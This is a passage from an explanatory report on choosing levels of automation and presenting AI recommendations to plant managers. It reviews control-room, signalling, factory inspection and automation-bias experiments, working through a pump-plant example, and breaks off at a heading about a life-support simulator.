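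In the second row, "failure" covers only complete breakdowns, in which people had to go back to doing the task by hand. Managers probably more often face a different kind of failure, in which the system keeps working but recommends the wrong spindle. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness.

### The boundary between analysis and choice

The six experiments that bear most directly on design compared systems that only helped people understand a situation with systems that also helped them choose an action. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, a much sharper trade-off than in the full set. According to the meta-analysis, there is therefore a critical boundary between information analysis and action selection. The proposed explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have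 to keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over.

In the pump plant, the boundary would fall between telling the manager that there is a 12 percent risk of a failure and telling her to order a spindle. The advice is therefore to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. The simpler rule of automating to a medium degree is wrong, according to the meta-analysis, because every increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

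But the evidence for the boundary is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, so the average of −0.90 comes from those two. Onnasch and her co-author Manzey had worked on both. After seeing the overall results, Onnasch and her co-authors looked for the boundary along with several other possible explanations, such as training and display design. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis for a designer to start from, but two experiments cannot establish it for every kind of work.

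A flight experiment had a similar result. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they controlled the weapon release themselves. Tracking was worst without any automation, so handing over the earlier steps did help them.

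### Eight crews in a nuclear simulator

Whether the trade-off affects experts in complex workplaces is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. In one of these, airline pilots did better with more automation. In another, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. The other two used military personnel and found no benefit for routine performance, which got worse in one of them. Most of these experiments were small. One had six participants and another had three per condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

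Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore ran their own experiment. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. They used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve failed to close.

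Under the lumberjack effect, more automation should have lowered the crews' workload and situation awareness and made them worse at handling the valve. Instead, their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and their workload and handling of the valve did not change significantly.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed but the procedure system did not. A working aid for handling faults may well help people handle a fault, however highly automated it is. In the pump plant, the equivalent would be to break a spindle and see whether the ordering system helps. To test the lumberjack effect, one would have to shut down the ordering system, or have it recommend the wrong spindle, and see how the manager copes.

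The objection is stronger for some purposes than for others. Many real accidents begin with a fault in the equipment around an automated system that works as designed, so the stuck valve was a realistic event. The two sides may be classifying the event differently. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article, which appears to preview the same experiment, lists the result under routine performance, while the later paper treats it as performance during a failure. The study did not measure both kinds of performance, so it could not show whether one improved as the other declined.

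The measure of situation awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process values, such as pressures, had been. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of a scenario, the crews might also have worked out what had gone wrong, even if they had been confused during it.

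Having only eight crews is a statistical problem mainly for the results that showed no effect. By a standard calculation, a difference between two conditions must be about 1.1 standard deviations for a comparison across eight crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A moderate decline in performance could easily have gone unnoticed. A non-significant result could therefore mean either that there was no effect or that there was too little data. A Bayesian analysis would have helped, because it can show how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a given size. The crews also met the same kind of fault four times, so they may have expected it after the first scenario.

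One result fitted the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, the operators' own ratings showed more trouble with being "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the system was doing. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and his co-authors find this hard to justify, since the operators were asked directly about the problem under study. Ratings are weak evidence about performance, but experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of the system before this leads to an error.

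Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their response to the critique. They can still claim that hardly any evidence from experts in realistic settings supports the trade-off, and that designers should be careful about relying on student experiments, but they have not shown that experts are immune to the trade-off. Their critics can point to a fairly consistent pattern in the laboratory, but concede that its relevance to complex workplaces "remains an open issue". The lumberjack effect is therefore a risk for a company to test for in its own plant, but it does not justify a fixed limit on automation.

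Some practitioners have also found the levels of little use for design. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that based their cockpit policies on a strict hierarchy of levels. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. Describing each function separately, as in the table for the spindle, avoids part of this problem.

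### Railway signallers with three levels of automation

Experts do benefit from automation in at least one realistic setting. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They used a training simulator that works like their real workstation. British signallers already use all three of the levels that the study compared:

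- With manual operation, the signaller sets the route for every train.
- With automatic fixed routes, the signaller sets up a path once and the system sends every arriving train along it. The signaller has to step in when a train needs a different path.
- With Automatic Route Setting, the system uses the timetable to choose the routes and to decide which train goes first when two are in conflict.

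Each signaller spent 30 minutes at each level. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so the signaller had to send trains around it. Every two minutes, he rated his workload from 1 to 9. At the end, the simulator gave a percentage score for how well the trains had kept to the timetable.

| | Manual operation | Automatic fixed routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
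| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Timetable score (percent) | 75.2 | 81.8 | 84.8 |

Workload fell with each level of automation, even during the disruption. However, the workload advantage of Automatic Route Setting over manual operation shrank from 2.6 points to 1.8 after the platform closure, when signallers who had been sitting back suddenly had to place blocks around the closed platform. With Automatic Route Setting, they spent about six minutes of each 15-minute half leaning back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds with manual operation.

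Fixed routes provided more than two-thirds of the improvement in the timetable score, and the remaining difference between the two automated levels was not statistically significant. Fixed routes contain hardly any intelligence. They repeat a choice the signaller has already made and leave the exceptions to him. Balfe and colleagues conclude that a middle level may deliver much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity. A plant could treat cheap spare parts the same way. The manager would set a rule once to keep 20 coolant filters in stock, and the system would reorder them until she changed it.

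The study does not contradict the lumberjack effect, because the automation never broke down. Balfe and colleagues note that the route-setting software cannot be relied on to decide correctly during disruption, but each 30-minute run received only one score, so a good first half could have hidden a poor second half. The researchers also did not measure situation awareness. The score may favour the software a little, since it rewards keeping to the timetable, which the software uses to set routes. The finding that the two automated levels scored about the same is also uncertain, because only six signallers took part.

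### Paper, screen and AI in a chemical control room

A larger experiment in Italy added support one step at a time. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, they spent an hour on three faults of increasing difficulty.

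The first group had procedures on paper and an unsorted list of alarms. The second also had paper procedures, but the system sorted its alarms by priority. The third could open the procedures on the screen. The fourth also received suggestions from an AI system for handling the fault. The team recorded response times, eye movements and heart rate, and asked participants to rate their workload. To measure situation awareness, observers asked participants during each fault why an alarm had gone off, what they intended to do and what they expected to happen next.

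The paper reports the team's observations but does not compare the groups statistically, so it cannot show which group controlled the plant best. The clearest difference was that participants with the unsorted alarm list reacted more slowly and often had to find the critical alarm by trial and error. Some found the right procedure only after the wrong one had failed. Sorting alarms is a form of information analysis, and it left every decision to the participant.

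Many participants ignored the AI suggestions and used the on-screen procedures, and some did not notice the suggestions at first. Others turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a procedure. Those who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. A few participants skipped important steps in the AI's instructions and failed to solve the problem.

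Amazu and colleagues therefore recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and see the AI's suggestions only if they ask for them. Nobody in the experiment worked that way, so the recommendation still needs testing. An operator who is overwhelmed by alarms may also not think to ask. A more secure lesson for a plant is that a new recommendation should replace or refer to the existing procedure. If the spindle system recommends one supplier and the purchasing handbook names another, the manager has to resolve the conflict before she can act.

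In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them did. This suggests that people who are left to choose do not always follow a sensible plan.

### From control rooms to management decisions

These experiments concern people who watch a process and may have to react within minutes. The manager has days to decide about the spindle and does not have to watch the stock count continuously, so some of the dangers are smaller for her. If the ordering system breaks down on Monday, she can phone the supplier on Tuesday, and losing a day is unlikely to cause an accident.

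Other dangers may be larger in management, because the effects of a bad decision can take longer to appear. An operator who opens the wrong valve usually sees a pressure change soon afterwards. If the system wrongly decides against ordering a spindle, nothing happens until another one fails, perhaps months later. By then the manager has made many other decisions and may have forgotten this one. A signaller learns from each delayed train whether the software chose badly, but the manager may see the consequences of only a few spindle orders in her whole career.

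Managers, too, might understand a situation better when they have to choose for themselves. The control-room studies cannot establish how large that effect would be for decisions that take days, so it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to those decisions.

The retail trials described earlier provide better evidence about managers, but they tested only who should make the final choice. At the car-parts retailer, that depended on whether the product was new or mature. The trials did not vary the earlier stages, so they cannot show whether the buyers would have chosen better with a good forecast and no recommendation.

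### Criteria for the spindle and the filters

A high level of automation is usually a sensible starting point for information acquisition and analysis, as long as the manager can access the underlying data. The evidence from sorted alarms supports this, and even the strongest advocates of the lumberjack effect see most of the danger in the later stages. Deciding when to let the system choose and act is harder, and depends on time, reversibility, the consequences of errors, frequency and the quality of the model.

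Time matters because a person's review delays the action. Suppose a week without a working machine costs the plant €7,500, and there is a 12 percent chance that a spindle fails before the new one arrives. Ordering a week later then costs €900 on average, or €180 per working day. A review that takes half an hour of the manager's time, worth €30, and delays the order by a day therefore costs €210. If the wrong spindle would waste €9,000, the review pays for itself when it has at least a 2.3 percent chance of preventing that mistake. If a spindle is overheating, the control software should stop the machine automatically, because the machine may be ruined before anyone has read the message. This reasoning uses simple arithmetic on the plant's own figures. The only relevant finding from the experiments is that people under time pressure may welcome help, as some of the chemical engineering students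 did.

Automating a step can be acceptable even when the system is sometimes wrong, if people can undo the action. If the supplier accepts cancellations for 48 hours, the system can place the order at once and the manager can check it the next morning. No one will check it if she is on holiday, so the system also needs a deputy to notify. For a part made to order, the system could reserve a production slot and leave the binding order to her. No experiment discussed here varied how easily people could undo an action, so this criterion is a matter of judgement.

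A plant has to consider the cost of both possible mistakes. An unnecessary spindle ties up €9,000 but will probably be useful one day, whereas a missing one could stop a machine for six weeks and cost €45,000. The plant might therefore let the system order spindles by itself but require the manager's approval before it decides *not* to replace one. Approval screens usually do the opposite and require approval only for spending. A company can find the cost of an error in its accounts. The laboratory evidence adds a reason for caution where a breakdown of the system itself would be expensive, but it doesn't establish how high a cost is acceptable.

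How often a decision recurs affects both how much time automation saves and how soon its error rate can be estimated. Suppose the plant orders coolant filters 200 times a year, at €40 per order, and the system gets 2 percent of the orders wrong. The four wrong orders waste at most €160. Having the manager spend five minutes on each order would cost €1,000, so her review would lose money even if she caught every error. A few months of filter orders are also enough to estimate the error rate. The plant may order a spindle only once in two years, so automating that order saves little time and provides almost no data. Rare decisions are therefore poor candidates for full automation even if the software seems reliable. However, managers who never make routine decisions may, over the years, lose the skill they need for the rare ones.

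Partial automation can also make economic sense. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a working paper presented by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, treats it as an option alongside no automation and full automation. The choice depends partly on a task's complexity, including how much of the work time and how many of the subtasks a company can automate. For the spindle, collecting the data may take up most of the manager's time. Automating that step would then save most of her time and still leave the decision to her.

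Model quality is the criterion with the best field evidence, which comes from the retail trials. It varies between products and machines, so a plant should set the level of automation for each kind of case rather than for the whole system, using the break-even formula where it has enough records. If M9 is a new machine with three months of vibration data, the system's estimate of its spindle's remaining life is little better than a guess, and the manager should make the choice. For M7, with ten years of records, the system's estimate may be better than hers.

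A semantic system can apply such distinctions automatically. The modellers could define an "automatic order" as one for a part that costs less than €200, that the supplier will take back and that the plant has ordered at least 20 times. A closed-world check would confirm that the part's record is complete. Orders that meet every condition go out without approval, and the rest go to the manager with the reason, such as "supplier does not accept returns". The coolant filters qualify, but the spindle's price alone rules it out. If a part's record doesn't say whether it is returnable, the check also sends the order to the manager, because an unnecessary review is safer than a wrong automatic order.

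The €200 limit and the 20 orders are still guesses. The plant can test them by sending a random half of the qualifying orders to the manager and comparing costs, shortages and surplus stock between the two halves. It should also occasionally shut down the ordering function for a day and time how long the manager takes to place an urgent order by hand. The shutdowns would test the lumberjack effect on the people and decisions that matter to the plant, which none of the experiments did.

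A run of 60 approved orders for drive belts is not enough reason to raise the limit, since the manager may have stopped checking them. The plant should also look at how many belts were left over at the end of the year and how often it ran out.

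## Presenting recommendations so that managers can understand them

When the system recommends machine M7 plus overtime for the 120 pump housings, the manager needs to know which machine will make how many housings, what that will cost and whether they will be ready for the truck. She may also want to know why the system ranks this plan above the contract shop. And she needs some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong, for example because it often underestimates how long repairs take. A screen can present one of these well and the others badly. For example, it can show the €3,100 price clearly but not show whether anyone has looked at M7's spindle.

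### From technical options to costs, savings and risk

Fenz starts from the problem that decision-makers often don't know the technology. A company's top managers may know how much they can invest and how much risk they will accept, but not how spending less on insulation would affect energy efficiency. His systems therefore describe each strategy by its consequences and keep most of the technical detail in the background. He calls this "decoupling" the technical side of a decision from its financial and political side.

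After combining the feasible measures into strategies, the system shows the figures that matter to the decision-maker. In Ecocities, users set a maximum investment, a minimum cut in CO₂ emissions and a share of renewable energy, then sort and filter the strategies. They see the individual measures only when they select a strategy. Semergy shows running energy costs and payback periods. AURUM, the information security system, shows the investment, the running costs and the risk that would remain across the whole organisation.

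The benefits of several measures usually can't be added up, although their costs often can. Suppose insulation cuts a building's heating demand by 30 percent, and a new boiler uses 20 percent less fuel for the same heat. Together they save 44 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), not 50. With a heating bill of €3,000 a year and an investment of €26,400, the payback period is 20 years, while adding the percentages would give less than 18. The system therefore has to calculate the benefit of every combination separately.

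### Five plans for 120 housings

For the breakdown of M4, the result might look like this:

| Strategy | Extra cost | Chance of missing the truck | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| M7 makes 80, M4 makes 40 after its repair | €3,100 | 20% | 10 hours |
| M7 makes all 120, with a night shift | €3,400 | 8% | 10 hours |
| M7 makes 80, the contract shop makes 40 | €3,600 | 5% | none |
| M7 makes 80, M4 and the contract shop make 20 each | €3,900 | 20% | 5 hours |
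| The contract shop makes all 120 | €7,200 | 10% | none |

The system can remove a strategy if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Splitting the last 40 housings between M4 and the contract shop costs more, carries more risk and needs more overtime than giving all 40 to the contract shop. Sending out all 120 doubles the cost and risk of sending out 40 and saves no overtime. A manager who cares only about these three criteria has no reason to choose either plan.

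Choosing among the other three takes judgement. The system recommends overtime on M4 because it picks the cheapest plan that should meet the deadline, without considering how likely a delay is. If missing the truck means a €4,000 penalty, the expected cost of this plan is €3,900 (€3,100 + 0.20 × €4,000). The night shift comes to €3,720 and the contract shop to €3,800, so the recommended plan has the highest expected cost of the three. The manager then has to decide whether saving €80 over the contract shop is worth ten hours of night work for the crew.

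She may also think that another delay would cost more than the penalty, because this customer has already had two late deliveries. If it would cost more than about €6,700, the contract shop becomes the cheapest plan as well. A useful screen would let her change the cost of a delay and see how the ranking changes. A single score out of 100 for each plan would hide that assumption in a weight that someone else chose.

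Removing inferior plans also leaves her less to check. IESE reports that most of Zara's managers were more likely to override recommendations when they had too many to go through. But she should be able to bring the removed plans back, because one may have a benefit that the three columns don't show. For example, sending all 120 housings to the contract shop would free M7 for another urgent order.

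### What the translation hides

Some users criticised Semergy's broad range of options, which includes unusual combinations of materials. These combinations are hard to notice in a table of costs and payback periods. An owner who sees an investment of €24,000 and a payback period of 14 years can't tell that no local builder has ever put these materials together. Such a renovation may look better on paper than a more familiar one, because product prices don't include the extra hours a builder needs for unfamiliar work.

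Fenz left this problem to further research. One remedy would be to record how often builders have used each combination and show that number beside the price. Deleting every unusual combination would be simpler, but it would also remove good ones that are unusual only because they are new.

Estimates also look more certain in a table than they are. The 5 percent risk for the contract shop might come from one late delivery in 20 jobs. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 percent, so the night shift might be the safer plan. Writing "late once in 20 jobs" in the table would help the manager judge how far to trust the figure.

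Fenz reports that users valued how easy the presentation was to understand, but he did not test what they understood. A company could test this by asking managers which plan they would choose if the penalty doubled, or which figure they trust least.

### A reasoner's justification

A program can explain why an option is on the list by using the reasoner to find a justification. This is a set of rules and facts from which the conclusion follows, but would no longer follow if any one of them were removed.

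For house H1, which qualified for gas heating, the justification contains the definition of a gas-heating candidate, the recorded facts about H1's chimney, gas access and panel radiator, and the statements that H1 is a building and that every panel radiator is a radiator. It omits the age of the roof and the price of insulation, which are also in the graph, because the conclusion does not depend on them.

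A program can find a justification by trial and error. It removes one statement from the model, runs the reasoner again, and puts the statement back only if H1 no longer qualifies. Once the program has tried every statement, the remaining ones form a justification. Practical tools narrow down the candidates first, since a large graph would otherwise need millions of runs.

A conclusion can have several justifications. If H1 also has underfloor heating, a second justification contains the underfloor heating instead of the radiator. If the conclusion is wrong, correcting only the radiator entry would still leave H1 on the list. The modellers have to find and correct a mistake in every justification to remove the wrong conclusion.

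In the pump plant, the justification for using M7 would include its five axes, its 20 free hours, Ines's certificate and her late shift. A manager who knows that Ines called in sick at six can reject the plan after reading one line. But a valid justification shows only that the conclusion follows from the model, which may be false or incomplete. If M7's spindle is in pieces and nobody has recorded it, every line may be true and the plan still won't work.

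The modellers can make some omissions easier to notice. If the rule for a rerouting candidate also requires a recent inspection, every justification for M7 will include an entry such as "passed inspection on Monday at 14:00". The manager who saw the dismantled spindle on Tuesday can then see that the entry is out of date.

A justification can't explain why an option is missing, because the reasoner never drew the conclusion. To explain a missing option, a program has to check each condition and report those that failed, such as "M2 has three axes and this operation needs five". A justification also doesn't explain the final choice. M7 is feasible in all three remaining plans, and the preference for overtime on M4 comes from the cost ranking, which a different program calculates.

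### Contrasts, feature weights and prose

A contrastive explanation explains a choice by comparing the recommended plan with an alternative. For example, the system might display, "Overtime on M4 ranks above the contract shop because it costs €500 less. The ranking does not account for the risk of delay. If overtime cost €50 more per hour, the two plans would cost the same." This shows the manager which assumption to question. However, the explanation's usefulness depends on the alternative. Almost any plan looks sensible next to the €7,200 one, so the manager should be able to choose the comparison herself.

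Feature weights explain predictions from statistical models, such as the 12 percent chance that a spindle will fail within six weeks. A common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the model predicts a 4 percent risk for an average spindle, 9 percent given only this spindle's strong vibration, 6 percent given only its age, and 12 percent given both. Vibration adds 5 points if it is included before age and 6 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.5 points. Age adds 2 or 3 points, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the 8-point difference between 4 and 12 percent.

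The arithmetic is exact, but it describes the model's calculation, not the condition of the spindle. A strong vibration reading would add the same 5.5 points if it came from a loose sensor. A manager could also misread the weight to mean that the risk will fall by 5.5 points if the mechanic dampens the vibration.

A language model can turn any of these explanations into ordinary sentences. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. A separate model predicts whether a placement will succeed, and a knowledge graph stores the prediction models, their training data and explanations such as Shapley values. To answer a question, GPT-4o picks the relevant class in the graph, then a starting item, and retrieves further items until it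 has enough information or finds nothing new. The team did not have GPT-4o write database queries because they regarded this as another source of error.

Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers for a developer and eight for a worker on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally gave middling to good marks for helpfulness and clarity. Their ratings of the worker answers varied more, and the marks for suitable length fell as the questions became more complex.

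None of the participants used the explanations to make a decision, though Bayer and colleagues present the results as evidence that such explanations support better decisions in manufacturing. The team had also checked the answers for factual errors beforehand, so the ratings concern only how well the text was presented. The raters were AI professionals judging what a worker would find helpful, and workers may judge differently.

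A fluent explanation can also give a reason that did not affect the recommendation. A plant can reduce this risk by having the language model rephrase the justification and the cost comparison, and by showing the original facts beside the text.

### Heatmaps on the factory floor

The best evidence that explanations improve industrial decisions comes from a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In it, 48 employees inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and a quality score from an AI system. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI had detected possible defects.

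| Percent | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Defective boards found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the keep rate (the share of faultless boards that people approved) and the catch rate (the share of defective boards that they rejected). The last two rows show these rates.

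The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, an accuracy of 97.5 percent. Workers who saw only the AI's score were right on about 93 percent of the boards. They rejected so many of its correct judgments that they could not have matched its accuracy even by catching all five errors. Workers with heatmaps needed to catch about 55 percent of the errors to match the AI. They caught nearly all of them and reached about 98.6 percent. In this factory, the heatmap raised workers' accuracy from below the AI's to above it.

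Everyone's catch rate depends on the same five boards, so other errors might have been harder to spot. Defects were also more common than in normal production, which may have kept the workers alert. But the improvement took no extra time, since both groups spent about five seconds per board. Online workers with no experience of the factory also improved, by 6.3 percentage points.

In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists used a similar system to find lung lesions on X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but only because the radiologists followed correct predictions more often (82.1 percent of the time instead of 72.4). They overruled wrong predictions less often, 50.8 percent of the time with heatmaps compared with 57.7 percent without. Explanations can therefore improve overall accuracy while making people somewhat worse at catching the system's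 errors.

Whether the AI alone or the radiologists with heatmaps did better depends on the measure. The AI was right on about 90 percent of all the X-rays, and the radiologists on only about 79 percent. But the radiologists found 90.4 percent of the images with lesions, compared with the AI's 71.4 percent, and missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024) are more cautious about highlighting. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, they simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, where participants looked for moulds with faulty bars. They conclude that explanations can discourage people from analysing the picture themselves, though individuals differed a great deal. Looking only at the marked area saves time if the mark is in the right place, but a person may miss the fault if it isn't.

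### Opaque advice on handbags

An earlier field experiment found better results with the less understandable system. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees at a fashion company who decide how many products to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, owner of the handbag brand Coach.

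For half of the decisions, employees received advice from a simple formula, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The two sets of recommendations were about equally good, yet employees accepted more of the model's advice and got better results with it. When they overruled the simple formula, stores ran out of stock more often and earned less.

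DeStefano and colleagues concluded from interviews that employees overestimated how well they understood the formula. When a number surprised them, employees made up a story about why the formula had gone wrong and corrected the number. The researchers called this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees could not do this with the opaque model, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

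The Tapestry experiment did not isolate the effect of being able to understand the advice, because the two systems also differed in their data and method, and colleagues had vouched for the opaque one. At Siemens, by contrast, both groups received the same scores. The Tapestry result is still a reason not to assume that people will use a simple method well because they can follow it, but it does not show that explaining the opaque model would have done harm.

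### Car prices and negative consultations

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether explanations lead people to abandon correct answers. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and the researchers compared their judgements before and after they saw an AI's advice. For 102 participants, the advice came with SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

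Participants averaged about 1.0 negative consultations and 0.6 cases in which the advice corrected a wrong answer. Those who received explanations rated the AI as more transparent. People who found it transparent also tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations.

The researchers' statistical model separates these effects. Perceived transparency had a direct association of −0.255 with negative consultations, which suggests that understanding the AI helped people resist bad advice. The indirect associations, +0.211 through trust and +0.217 through responsibility, outweighed this apparent benefit, giving a total of +0.173.

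But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and they measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Some participants may have reported more trust because they had just followed the AI's advice. In the simple comparison between the groups, the correlation between receiving explanations and negative consultations was only 0.105, or roughly 0.3 more negative consultations per person over the 12 cars. A correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance in about one in seven experiments of this size, so the study does not establish that explanations increase negative consultations.

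Transparency's total association with helpful changes was 0.174, almost the same as with harmful ones, although Matschak and colleagues also stress that it worked differently for good and bad advice. Plausibly, people who find a system transparent follow it more often whether it is right or wrong. This would usually help if the system were right 95 percent of the time.

### Why the experiments disagree

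Much of the disagreement probably arose because only some of the explanations made the advice easier to check. A Siemens worker could compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see whether the component was there. A SHAP chart might show that high mileage lowered the estimated price of a car, but the participant still couldn't see the true price. The employees at Tapestry had to judge future sales, which nobody could check at the time. An explanation that people can't check against anything may still change how much they trust the advice.

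Expertise helps when it gives people something to check the explanation against. The Siemens employees had almost 14 years' experience on average, yet the online workers improved almost as much, because comparing two pictures takes little knowledge of electronics. Experience did not protect the employees at Tapestry from overconfidence. A production manager who has just walked past M7 can check a statement about its spindle better than a more senior colleague who has not seen the machine that morning.

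The studies also measured different things. Participants in the screw-placing study rated answers, which shows whether they liked them. Other studies measure how far people move towards the advice. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, researchers used the "weight of advice", the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the original estimate and the advice. Someone who moves from 25 to 75 percent after the AI recommends 50 overshoots the advice, with a weight of 2. The researchers found no significant effect of interpretability on trust measured this way. Following the advice exactly gives a weight of 1, which is good only if the advice is right. A company that wants better decisions has to measure how often the final decision is correct, as Senoner and colleagues did.

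### Showing when the system is likely to be wrong

None of these experiments tested a reasoner's justification on managers, but they suggest treating facts a manager can check differently from forecasts she can't. For M7, the screen can show the few facts most likely to have changed, with the time of each entry, such as "Ines on late shift, entered Monday" and "M7 inspected Monday, 14:00". For M4's repair, a list of the inputs behind the estimate could lead her to make up a story, as the employees at Tapestry did. It is more useful to show her a record of past estimates, such as "4 of the last 20 repairs took longer than predicted".

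These lines belong next to the recommendation, because a manager may not open a separate explanation. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes a working paper by Chan, who found that people sometimes don't want information that would make a decision harder or more uncomfortable. The full justification can stay one click away. The cheesemakers' system presents such details in a sensible order, starting with the most general explanation of a fault and getting more specific until it reaches an action. Buche and colleagues intended this mainly for junior technicians, but an experienced manager may want to go straight to the facts about M7.

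The plant could test the screen by replaying past breakdowns with and without these lines and comparing the managers' keep and catch rates. The planted errors should include some that the lines reveal, such as an old shift plan, and some that they don't, such as a broken clamp on M7 that appears only in the mechanic's notes. A manager who has ticked off every fact on the screen may feel that she has checked the whole plan and leave the notes unread.

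## Testing for automation bias and reducing it

A manager who accepts 94 percent of the system's recommendations may be checking all of them or none. Suppose the system makes 400 recommendations, 360 of them right, and two managers each accept 377. Whenever either manager rejects a wrong recommendation, they replace it with a plan that works.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 360) | 349 | 357 |
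| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 40) | 28 | 20 |
| Final decisions that are right (of 400) | 361 | 377 |

If the plant had always followed the system, 360 decisions would have been right. Manager A gets one more right than that and manager B gets 17 more, although their agreement rates are the same.

Even the count of 28 wrong recommendations that A accepted doesn't measure how far the system misled her, because she might have made some of the same mistakes alone. Suppose she had written down her own plan before seeing each recommendation, and 20 of those 28 plans were right. Those 20 cases are negative consultations. In the other eight, the system failed to help her but did not make her decision worse.

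Missed problems, such as M9 drifting out of tolerance without an alarm, need a separate count because they do not appear in the log of recommendations. A company can find them only by checking cases in which the system gave no alarm or recommendation.

A published rate also depends on which cases it is a percentage of. If A's own plan was right in 30 of the 40 cases with wrong advice, she abandoned it in 20 of those 30, or 67 percent. The same 20 cases are only 5 percent of all 400 decisions.

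### Pathologists who judged the same images twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) first asked 28 pathology experts to estimate, without AI advice, what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the threshold for a type of DNA test.

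In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times. The researchers therefore report an automation bias rate of 7 percent (38 of 560). This understates how readily the experts followed bad advice, because the 560 include the cases in which the AI was right. But some of these 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. No group judged the images twice without it, and an expert who estimates 24 percent one day might well estimate 27 percent two weeks later.

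The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points, even though more of these 67 switches did harm than good. The same could happen with a plant's delivery dates if the system improved most estimates by an hour but pushed a few past the truck's departure.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

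There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without (*p* = 0.017). Moving about halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either, but it is a mistake when the AI is wrong and the expert had good reason to know better.

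### A wrong diagnosis in a life-support simulator

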